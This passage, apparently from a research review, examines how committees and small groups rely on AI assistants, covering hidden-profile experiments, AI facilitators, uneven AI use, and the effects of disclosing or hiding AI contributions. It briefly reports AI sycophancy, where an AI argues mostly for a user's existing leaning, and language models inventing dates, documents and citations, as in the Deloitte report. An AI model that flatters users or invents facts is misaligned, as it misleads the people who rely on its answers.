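None of these experiments had two people review a language model's answer. The social part of the problem should apply to language models too, because a person can leave the checking to a colleague whether the machine produces an alert or a page of advice. The planner may assume that the buyer has checked the assistant's answer, while the buyer may take the planner's agreement as a sign that the planner checked it.

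The main difference is that Skitka's students had a gauge they knew was always right. They could check a directive against it in a moment, and they often didn't. The purchasing committee has no such gauge for whether the pumps will arrive on time. Someone must find newer records or call the supplier, who may be too optimistic. People might skip these slow checks even more often than quick ones. But committee members, unlike the students, aren't steering with a joystick while they decide, and they can divide the work by checking different sources.

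Checking a language model's output also takes more judgment. In the rail experiment, people were more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it. The aids in the flight simulation gave no arguments for their directives, whereas a language model gives reasons that may persuade a second reader as easily as the first. Two members can therefore both read carefully and still accept the same wrong answer, and individual feedback would not help because neither has loafed.

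*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested how people checked the factual accuracy of sentences on which an AI model had low confidence. They tended to rely too much on the AI's judgment when it came with evidence and reasoning, or with a confidence score. Seeing two AI outputs with contrasting judgments seemed to reduce this tendency. As in Skitka's engine scenario, people judged better when they could see the conflict. The engineer may therefore help the committee more by reporting the idle machines before the committee discusses the buyer's page than by reading that page a second time.

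## Experiments on group discussion with an AI participant

Psychologists study how groups share information with the hidden-profile task, in which each member receives some facts that the others don't, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling what they know. Since Stasser and Titus published *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* in 1985, experiments have repeatedly found that groups talk mostly about what everyone knows, and often choose the wrong option as a result. Researchers have recently added AI systems to these discussions as members with their own facts, as facilitators, and as dissenters.

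### How a hidden profile misleads a group

*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the task in which three people choose one of four pilots for an airline. Each candidate has ten equally weighted attributes, some good and some bad. All three members know the same four attributes of each candidate, and each member also knows two that the others don't.

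| Candidate | What everyone knows | What each member sees | All facts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 1 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |
| Alpha, Beta and Delta (each) | 4 good, 0 bad | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Gamma is the best candidate but looks the worst to each member. If the three vote right away, Gamma will probably lose, even though nobody has misread anything. Adding up their opinions doesn't help, because all three count the same four points in Alpha's favour, while each knows only two of Alpha's six faults.

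Groups fail to pool their facts partly because a fact known to several people has more chances to come up. If each member mentions any given fact 40% of the time, a private fact comes up 40% of the time and a fact that all three members know comes up 78% of the time. Zercher and colleagues add that groups bargain over the preferences they arrived with instead of going through the facts, and that people trust a fact more when somebody else can confirm it. This last tendency puts the engineer at a disadvantage, because nobody else on the committee visited the plant.

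### An AI member with all the facts or only some

Zercher and colleagues gave the pilot task to 215 students in 81 teams. Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and Alex, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 that had all 40 facts. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only that person's facts. The researchers told the teams with Alex that it had relevant information, but not how much. These teams talked face to face and typed their questions to Alex on a laptop.

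| Team | Private facts the team mentioned | Teams that followed Alex's recommendation | Teams that chose Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 39% | n/a | 28% |
| Three people, Alex with all the facts | 79% | 79% | 68% |
| Two people, Alex with one member's facts | 58% | 41% | 29% |

A team choosing at random would have been right 25% of the time, so only the fully informed Alex made a clear difference. It did so by recommending Gamma, the right candidate, though about a third of the teams chose someone else. Few organizations have an assistant that already has all the information their members have.

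The version of Alex that had only some of the facts recommended a wrong candidate, as a person with the same facts probably would have. Its teammates questioned its answers more than twice as often as the other teams did, asked it for advice more often and trusted it less. They also discussed its private facts at length, then usually chose a candidate at least one of them had preferred before the discussion.

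Zercher and colleagues see this mistrust as a new imbalance that the AI introduced. No person on the team could confirm Alex's private facts, and the recordings suggest that these facts surprised people more than a colleague's private facts did. The teams had good reason to distrust the recommendation, because it was wrong, but they made too little use of the accurate facts behind it, which they needed. Only five of the 22 teams that got Alex's complete list of facts chose Gamma. These teams also had fewer people, which may have contributed to this result.

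The finance officer's assistant also has facts that nobody else on the committee can confirm, and those facts are more useful to the committee than its answer of "no".

### AI facilitators that know nothing about the options

An AI can also run the discussion without holding any of the facts. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, with instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of each city's pros and cons. It often called on silent members by name.

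Groups with the facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without any help, and every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. Their decisions were no better. They chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for the unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

If the groups had scored each city by the facts they mentioned, adding a point for each advantage and subtracting one for each drawback, 63% of the groups with the AI facilitator and 60% of the unaided groups would have chosen the best city. Their actual choices depended more on what they had heard about the city that looked best at the start.

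In November, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, reported a more successful facilitator. They had 138 groups of three choose a candidate for a university post. After each message, GPT-5 judged whether the group needed a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or an argument for another candidate, and it intervened only if one of these seemed useful enough. All three members voted for the best candidate in 33% of groups without the facilitator and 57% of those with it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

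The newer model and better timing may explain some of the contrast, but Córdova and colleagues also set an easier problem. Each member's facts favoured a different candidate, which gave the members a reason to compare their facts, whereas in the city task all five members' facts favoured the same wrong city. Córdova and colleagues also told participants that they could identify the best candidate by counting "exceptional" ratings.

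The two studies also counted success differently. Alsobay and colleagues took the majority's choice as the group's decision, whereas Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Their facilitator made unanimous votes much more likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a lone holdout to join a majority that was already right, which wouldn't change the outcome under majority rule. The same may be true of the private facilitator, because it improved the score without significantly increasing the number of private facts members shared about the best candidate.

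### An AI teammate that talks the most

An AI that joins in as an ordinary colleague may weaken the exchange between people. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a paper that Nixon, Choi and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, published in July. Student teams had about 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send rescuers after a climber stranded in a storm. Sixteen teams had two students and an AI built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was given the persona of a fellow student. Seventeen teams had three students. That makes 83 students, but SmarterArticles gives a total of 80, so a few teams may have been one short.

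The researchers used software that measures how closely each message relates to earlier ones. The AI contributed the most to the conversation in all 16 of its teams, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. Students in these teams also responded less to what their teammates wrote, with an average responsiveness score of 0.065, compared with 0.098 in the all-student teams. The score for how much others took up their ideas was lower by a similar proportion. The gap was there from the start of the discussion.

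Students with an AI teammate also felt that influence was less equally shared. Their sense of belonging was lower (an average of 4.58 compared with 5.27), but the difference was only borderline significant. The more the AI talked, as a share of the conversation, the less valued the students felt (a correlation of −0.52, from only 16 teams).

The experiment's main weakness is that the AI teams had two students and the others had three. A student with one human teammate has fewer human messages to respond to, so a fairer comparison would have included pairs of students without an AI. Team size probably doesn't fully explain why students in the AI teams wrote less, though, since one might expect each student to write more when fewer people are in the chat.

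The rescue question had no right answer, so the study can't show that the AI made decisions worse. An AI might make them worse in a hidden-profile task, because a fact known to only one member has little effect unless someone else takes it up. Yet the pilot-selection teams with Alex mentioned more of these facts than the teams without it. The results may differ because Alex mostly waited for questions, while the Irvine AI took part throughout. A committee that wants an assistant in the meeting could therefore have it speak only to answer questions.

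### Staged and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the view a group is moving towards. In 2024, Chiang, Lu and colleagues built one from a language model for groups that were already receiving recommendations from another AI. They found some evidence that groups relied on the other AI more appropriately when the devil's advocate argued against its recommendations. Córdova and colleagues borrowed the idea for their facilitator but combined it with summaries and nudges, so their experiment can't show how much the dissent contributed.

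Research on human groups gives reasons to doubt that assigning an AI to dissent will help. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissenters stimulated better thinking than people playing devil's advocate. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the usual objections to assigned devil's advocates. These advocates often don't hold the view they defend, they risk being shunned when they challenge powerful members, and they can't speak for objections that colleagues have kept to themselves. Giving the job to an AI removes the personal risk but leaves the other two problems.

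Lee and colleagues put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and had them choose an employee to promote or a contractor to hire. The instructions steered seniors towards a safe option and juniors towards a bold one. Juniors also believed that their pay depended on the seniors' opinion of them.

Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted a counterargument every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this option. Afterwards, the juniors rated the discussions from 1 to 7. Psychological safety here means feeling able to disagree without suffering for it.

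| Average rating by juniors | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and relayed objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The discussion went better for juniors when the AI raised its own counterarguments, and some felt less conspicuous because they were no longer the only ones disagreeing. Having the AI relay a junior's objections did harm. Juniors expected their views to carry more weight coming from the AI, but the seniors ignored them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and by then the conversation might have moved on.

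Only 12 juniors tried each version, and the participants were strangers acting out a hierarchy. The final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Since neither option was correct, the experiment measured how people felt about dissent and could not test whether dissent improved their judgment.

The relay failed at least partly because it hid where the objections came from. The juniors in Lee and colleagues' study lost credibility when an AI presented their analysis, unlike the planner in the purchasing committee, who gains credibility by presenting an AI's answer as personal analysis. If the engineer reported the idle machines through an AI assistant, colleagues would not know that the report came from someone who had been to the plant, which is the best reason to believe it.

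The pilot-selection results fit the older view that sincere dissent is more valuable. Of the seven teams without AI that chose Gamma, six had at least one member who preferred Gamma before the discussion. So did all eight successful teams whose Alex had partial facts. This doesn't prove that their arguments changed anyone's mind, since these members also brought a vote for the right candidate. But it suggests that a group benefits from learning who already disagrees, and why, before asking a machine to invent objections.

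Dissent can also discourage people from following correct advice, as with Tsuchiya and Baba's AI panels. A devil's advocate that has no information about the case will object to good decisions as readily as to bad ones.

### Do groups rely on AI more than individuals do?

The few direct comparisons of groups and individuals have produced conflicting results. *When in Doubt!* (Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2024) reports that an earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues found that groups over-relied on AI more often than individuals did when judging whether defendants would reoffend. The groups were not necessarily more accurate.

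Natali, Marconi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students, 22 of whom worked alone with an AI while the rest formed six teams of four. The researchers prepared the AI's answers in advance, and 13 of those answers were right. AI help improved both individual and team results, but discussion with other people helped more. The teams also seemed to rely on the AI less than individuals did.

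Six teams are too few to be conclusive, but the results may conflict because the groups faced different kinds of questions. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the AI's answer is wrong, but nobody can prove in advance that a defendant will reoffend or that the pumps will be late, so a group has fewer grounds for rejecting a confident recommendation.

Salimzadeh and Gadiraju's own experiment at Delft University of Technology complicates this explanation. In it, 256 people worked in pairs to find the most efficient of ten travel routes. Each person first chose alone, and the partners then discussed their choices, saw an AI's recommendation and agreed on a final answer. The AI was right on two of the three tasks. Some pairs had exact information about things like traffic and weather, while others had only ranges or probabilities.

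| | Exact information | Uncertain information |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' first choices right | 87% | 45% |
| Pairs' final choices right | 91% | 51% |
| Pairs' final choices that matched the AI's | 65% | 43% |

Pairs with exact information agreed with the AI about as often as it was right, and they were usually right themselves. Pairs with uncertain information agreed with it less often, on only 43% of the tasks, although they needed more help. The AI was right on 67% of the tasks, so these pairs must have rejected at least a third of its correct recommendations. They were right 51% of the time but would have been right 67% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

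The experiment shows that discussion doesn't reliably stop people from ignoring good advice. But it had no condition in which people used the AI alone, so it can't show whether working in pairs caused this under-reliance. It also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of talking to a partner, because both came between the first choice and the final one. The pairs saw only three recommendations, so they had no way to learn how accurate the AI was.

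## Teams in which some members rely on AI far more than others

In most of the experiments on group discussion, every member had the same access to the AI. At work, one committee member may consult an AI assistant every day while another has never used one.

### How unevenly people use AI at work

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a regularly updated survey of American employees, found in August 2026 that 16% used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. The other 47% used it less often or never. A random group of five employees would therefore include, on average, about one daily user and two people who rarely or never use AI at work.

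Committee members aren't chosen at random, and AI use varies with the kind of work. Daily use was 44% in technology companies, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the seven other industries surveyed. In 2025, Gallup found that 27% of white-collar employees used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 9% of production and front-line workers.

AI use also rises with rank. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* shows that the gap has widened between leaders, defined as people who manage other managers, and lower-ranking employees.

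| Use AI at least a few times a week | 2023 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 17% | 51% |
| Managers | 15% | 36% |
| Employees who manage nobody | 9% | 26% |

Unequal access to tools explains only part of why leaders use AI more than other employees. Even in organizations that provided AI tools, Gallup found that 67% of leaders used AI frequently, compared with 46% of employees who manage no one. Leaders do more writing, planning and analysis, tasks that suit current AI assistants.

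Gallup draws random samples and doesn't sell AI models, although it sells advice on adopting them. The figures are self-reported, so they may miss people who don't want to be seen using AI.

### Pairs with one AI user

Han and Ren (2025), in *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity*, tested uneven access with 120 students at a Chinese university, working in 60 pairs. Each pair wrote a short press release for an electric bicycle without AI, then another for augmented-reality glasses. For the second release, one randomly chosen member could use the AI assistant Kimi in 40 pairs, and both members could in the other 20. Marketing professionals rated the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

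| | No AI (first task) | One member with AI | Both members with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4.98 | 5.65 | 5.25 |
| Minutes taken | 30.5 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| Difference between what the two members said | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Pairs in which only one member used AI wrote the best texts and finished soonest. The comparison with pairs in which both members used AI is more reliable than the comparison with no AI, because Han and Ren randomly assigned pairs to have one or two AI users. The comparison with no AI also reflects a different product and the practice pairs had gained on the first task.

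The scores in the last row come from software that compares the meaning of everything each member said, and a higher score means less similar speech. Members said more similar things when both had AI. Pairs with one AI user disagreed and showed tension more often than pairs with two, and one member tended to ask most of the questions. Han and Ren conclude that uneven access improved the text by giving the pair a wider range of views, and that having one member ask and the other answer saved time.

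The first conclusion is less certain than the result. If one member reads out the AI's draft while the other asks questions about it, their speech will differ a great deal even if the second member has no independent view of the product. The researchers also did not vary the range of views directly, so some other difference between the conditions may have produced the better texts.

### How AI changed the work of technical and commercial staff

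*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 791 experienced professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Outside experts scored the proposals without knowing how people had produced them.

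| | Average quality, in standard deviations above people alone without AI | Proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI scored higher than pairs without it, but the difference could be due to chance for both average quality and top proposals.

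Technical staff working alone without AI tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff commercial ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI. Proposals from pairs without AI clustered at the technical and commercial ends of the range, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues take as a sign that one member's perspective often dominated. Pairs with AI produced proposals spread more evenly between those ends.

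This is probably good for product development, since a product has to be both feasible and saleable. It is more worrying for a committee that wants a second opinion. If a technical and a commercial colleague each ask the same model, they may give more similar answers than they would have based on their own training, and the committee will have fewer chances to notice what one of them missed. However, the experiment measured how technical the proposals were, not whether the two groups also began to make the same mistakes.

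Its finding about choosing between ideas is the most relevant to the committee's problem. Participants wrote five ideas, then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for AI users, whether they worked alone or in pairs. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have affirmed whatever people proposed, or that people understood AI-assisted ideas less thoroughly and so judged them less well. The AI users still ended up with better ideas because all five of their ideas were better to begin with. One possible remedy is to have a colleague who hadn't used the AI choose, but the experiment didn't test this.

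Neither experiment tested how a team settles conflicting claims. A press release or a product idea can be better or worse, but it can't be wrong in the way that a claim like "the pumps will arrive on time" can. The Procter & Gamble study also didn't include pairs with unequal access to AI.

### Two views of the heavy user

If the purchasing committee had to choose between giving everyone an assistant and giving one only to the buyer, one argument for limiting it to the buyer is that judging AI output is a skill. Someone who uses an assistant every day has seen it invent a delivery date and knows to ask which of its claims go beyond the briefing file. The other four members, who haven't already read the assistant's answer, can compare it with what they know from other sources. Their errors are then largely independent of the assistant's, which they wouldn't be if all five consulted the same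 model.

The opposing case is that AI gives its heaviest users more influence than their judgment deserves. The buyer can bring a well-argued page on every agenda item. The page becomes the starting point for discussion, and anyone who disagrees has to answer it. Mistakes in the page also spread. The planner repeats a wrong figure from it in a memo, and the finance officer builds a forecast on the memo. By the time of the meeting, three people are confirming one model's error, though two of them have never used AI. Heavy users are also more often senior, which makes it harder to object.

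Researchers could test these views against each other by measuring whether heavy users are better at rejecting wrong answers and whether their colleagues form a judgment before hearing the AI's.

### Do heavy users recognize wrong answers?

A heavy user protects the committee only by rejecting wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose the assistant is wrong about 10 orders in 100. A buyer who has become generally suspicious and discards 30% of both the right and the wrong answers passes on 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so the answers that reach the committee are still 90% right. A buyer who rejects six of the ten wrong answers and nine of the right ones passes on 81 right and 4 wrong, which is 95% right.

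Practice alone may not teach people even a general suspicion of AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. For the first four questions, the AI was consistently right for some participants and consistently wrong for others. In the fifth conversation, participants who had been told the correct answer after each earlier one accepted the reliable AI's answer 67% of the time and the unreliable AI's answer 21% of the time. Participants who got no feedback accepted the reliable AI's answer 38% of the time and the unreliable AI's answer 48% of the time.

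Five conversations are very different from a year of daily use. The questions were also hard, and students in a preliminary test got fewer than half right even though each had only two options. People may notice errors more easily in work they know. Still, if nobody compares the assistant's predictions with the actual delivery dates, the buyer is in much the same position as the participants who received no feedback.

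Jones and colleagues also found that the AI's arguments for true answers persuaded participants more than its arguments for false ones only if participants had started out confident in their own answer. This suggests that knowledge of the subject matters more than familiarity with the assistant. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) offers some support for this. When an AI wrongly labelled examples from tutoring, experienced tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for members of the public. The tutors' advantage was small, and it was no longer statistically reliable when the AI also gave written reasons.

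In the trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, a team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used AI. Middling teams best balanced accepting and rejecting the AI's advice, while at least one strong team rejected too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. With only nine teams, this is at most a hint, but it is a reason not to assume that the best engineer will also be the best judge of an AI assistant.

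The most favourable evidence about frequent users comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest and what to forecast for the stock market. Some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who had not talked to the AI. This convergence was larger among people who used AI at least weekly.

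Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn to allow for an AI's flattery and extract the information. But people who follow AI advice more closely would also move closer together, so the result doesn't show that frequent users are better at spotting errors. If consulting an AI brings colleagues with opposite views closer together, a committee may also lose a disagreement that would have prompted it to check.

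Survey evidence is also inconclusive. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which sells AI products. After adjusting for how useful, exciting and worrying people found AI, they found that those very familiar with it had 2.3 times the odds of trusting its output compared with those who weren't familiar with it. The very familiar group also had 2.6 times the odds of thinking AI often makes mistakes. Familiar users may know that AI is fallible and trust it anyway, as Skitka's students did with their automated aid.

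*Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) summarizes a study by Lepp and Kaimre of 231 computer science students. Students who relied more often on chatbots tended to perform worse, but this doesn't show that chatbots hurt their performance, because struggling students may ask for more help.

A company could try to train its specialists to recognize a model's typical failures. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why a 2023 attempt at such training hadn't made people more accurate when they used the model. One explanation is that a person may correctly distrust the model but be unable to solve the problem alone, so the final answer is wrong and the training appears useless. The skill could still help in a committee, because the buyer who distrusts an answer can hand the question to the engineer.

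### Do heavy users have more influence?

Direct evidence on these teams is scarce. Han and Ren propose that access to AI acts as a mark of status, so the member without it asks questions and defers to the member who has it. But their measure shows only that one member asked more than the other, not whether that member was the one without AI.

The evidence that AI-written arguments persuade people is better. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants accepted an AI's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time. But the seniors in Lee and colleagues' Korean groups ignored objections that an AI posted under its own name. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, treats a person passing on AI content, as the buyer does, as a separate case. Colleagues who would ignore a chatbot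 may well listen to the buyer. If so, the heavy user has both an AI's arguments and a colleague's standing, but none of these studies measured the effect of the two together.

### Why colleagues should judge first

Members who don't use AI are independent checks only if they reach a view before they hear the AI's. Suppose the buyer's AI assistant is right 90% of the time, and two colleagues who judge the order separately are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Both colleagues will disagree with the assistant 49% of the time when it is wrong, but only 9% of the time when it is right. If the committee investigates whenever both disagree, it will investigate about 13 orders in 100 and catch about half of the assistant's errors. If the colleagues instead hear the buyer first and go along, this rule will catch none of the errors because it will never trigger an investigation.

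An experiment to separate the two views would therefore vary when teams write down their judgments. Some would do so before the AI user spoke and others afterwards, on questions with known answers, including some the AI got wrong. The AI users would include both frequent and occasional users with equal knowledge of the subject. Han and Ren's pairs had no step for writing down judgments, and those with one AI user took only ten minutes in total, which left the other member little time to think about the product alone.

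## AI contributions that are not labelled: experiments, surveys and two public cases

Having colleagues judge an order before the AI user speaks works only if the committee knows who used AI. The purchasing committee doesn't know, because the planner presented an assistant's "yes" as personal analysis. A chair looking for independent opinions would therefore ask the planner for one.

### How a hidden source misleads a group

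The committee counts the buyer's and the planner's answers as two, and it also checks the planner's answer in the wrong way. When a colleague makes a forecast, people ask about judgment, such as whether the planner allowed for the December holidays. But language models also invent documents, dates and events, which colleagues seldom do. Members who believe the planner has been through the delivery record have no reason to ask whether a particular delivery took place.

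The committee also judges the answer by the planner's reputation. Suppose the planner's own forecasts are right 90% of the time and the assistant's are right 70%. The committee will plan for a 10% chance of error when the real chance is 30%. If the assistant were the better forecaster, hiding its role would make the committee too cautious.

Some of the damage lasts beyond the decision. If the pumps arrive late, the committee will count the error against the planner and not the assistant, so the track records that Goldman valued so highly will be wrong for both.

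Even careful readers are unlikely to notice unlabelled AI contributions. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which readers of professional-quality public health messages did not suspect AI involvement when nobody disclosed it.

### How many people hide their use of AI, and why

Hiding AI use at work seems to be common. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report, and 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own. That figure doesn't show how often they did so, or whether the work affected anyone's decision. Respondents may also have hidden their AI use from the survey. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites a study by Ling and colleagues in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where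 they had little to lose.

People have more to lose at work. Almog also cites research by Yang and colleagues in which physicians took a less favourable view of peers who relied on generative AI and thought their clinical skills were weaker. A doctor on a diagnostic panel who expects that reaction has a reason to present an AI's suggestion as their own.

In July 2025, Almog ran an experiment to measure how such worries affect accuracy, hiring 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". One later withdrew their data. The workers chose a category, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch if it differed from their choice. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. They earned $10, and a human resources specialist's scores helped decide which of them could repeat the job for $20.

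For 150 workers, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were right. For the other 299, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

| | AI reliance hidden from the specialist | AI reliance visible |
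|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The small difference in first answers could be due to chance, but the other differences are statistically reliable. Workers whose reliance was visible didn't become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly reversed 14% of the switches in the data from workers whose reliance was hidden, their average gain from using the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points. Workers with visible reliance gained 20.3 points, about what they would have gained by rejecting the extra recommendations at random. They still kept most of the benefit, and even the workers with hidden reliance would have been right more often, on average, if they had accepted every recommendation.

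Almog tried to reassure about half of the workers whose reliance on AI was visible by telling them that the specialist already knew of their strong record on Upwork, but they behaved just like the rest of that group. Many said that knowing their record raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

The workers seem to have mainly feared looking unsure of themselves. After the task, each worker chose one quality for the employer to praise in public feedback. Among those who expected the feedback to mention how much they had used AI, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% among those whose feedback wouldn't mention it. Almog then asked the workers who expected their AI use to be mentioned whether to include it, and about 30% wanted it left out. The instructions had warned them that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which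 may have prompted some of these answers.

The warning was accurate, at least for employers who thought like the workers. Almog rehired some of the workers to score other workers' records. They were paid partly based on how well a partner did on the next job, and they were more likely to get a partner they had scored highly. Even so, they lowered a worker's score slightly more for accepting three extra AI answers than for getting one answer wrong.

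The specialist in this experiment had power over the workers' future pay, which a committee colleague usually lacks. But in a companion experiment, Almog found that people relied less on AI when observed, even if the observer's opinion had no effect on their earnings. The planner might therefore respond to a disclosure rule by using the assistant less. The harm from this is less clear for the committee than it was for the individual workers. If the buyer has already brought the assistant's answer, a planner who sticks to their own judgment may be less accurate but more useful, because the committee then has a second source.

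### The trust that people lose by disclosing

People who admit to using AI are trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a University of Arizona news article, summarizes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. It reports that trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, 18% when investors saw that a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. Participants who frequently used AI reacted the same way. Saying that the AI had only proofread the text, or that a person had reviewed the output, did not prevent the drop in trust. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

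In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT gave the director an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI. They also considered the director less committed and less authentic, and the director's working practices less typical.

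People expect personal attention in a dismissal letter, and they may mind the use of AI less in a delivery forecast. Schilke and Reimann also point out that their research concerns people judging someone they hardly know. A committee that has worked with the planner for ten years has other evidence for judging them.

Lower trust is sometimes justified. If the committee trusted the planner's "yes" because the planner is usually right, it should trust that answer less after learning that it came from a weaker source. Losing trust is harmful when people discount an answer that deserved their confidence or stop paying attention to it. In Long's experiment, people who knew from the start that AI had produced the health message retained 17% less of its information. But early disclosure preserved the credibility of the institution behind the message, whereas revealing the AI use afterwards substantially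 damaged trust in the source.

### Telling radiologists who read first

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether knowing the source leads to better decisions, using cases with known answers. The study used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each marked suspicious areas as first readers. Four other radiologists then reviewed all the cases with one first reader's marks on the screen. They could accept, reject or add marks, and their decision was final, without the arbitration that many screening programmes use.

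For each second reader, the researchers chose at random which cases would show the AI's marks and which would show a radiologist's. They also chose at random when to reveal the source. The marks looked the same either way.

Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had read first and 13.6% when they didn't. Disclosure also raised the odds of a correct final decision by 42%, after adjustment for breast density and whether the first reader was an AI. According to the paper's abstract, the extra corrections came from disclosing that the first reader was an AI. But both correction rates combine human and AI first readers, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI label and how much from knowing that a colleague had made the marks.

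At the setting used in the study, the AI alone was right 74.0% of the time, compared with an average of 84.5% for the radiologists, mostly because it raised more false alarms. After the second reading, accuracy was 80.8% when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had. (The abstract presents the 80.8% as the AI's own accuracy.) After accounting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a right final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first, mainly because second readers rejected its false alarms.

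Second readers also rejected 13 of the AI's marks that had correctly identified a cancer. They knew the mark came from the AI in seven of these cases and did not know in the other six. There is therefore no sign that disclosure caused the mistakes, but 13 cases are too few to rule it out.

The radiologists knew how to use this information because, before the study, each had practised on ten cases and received a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failings. A committee that reads "AI-assisted" on the planner's forecast has no such summary. The unusually large share of cancers in the study may also have made the radiologists more vigilant than in ordinary screening. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

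### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte, which it had paid about A$440,000. The review examined the computer system that helps penalize welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations to look for work. It cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

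Deloitte's team introduced the references. Its reviewers could have caught them by looking them up, and so could the department's officials before they published the report. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who studies health and welfare law, exposed the references by alerting the media. The Associated Press reported in October that Rudge had noticed that the report credited a Sydney law professor with a book that Rudge had never heard of and that sounded implausible for that author.

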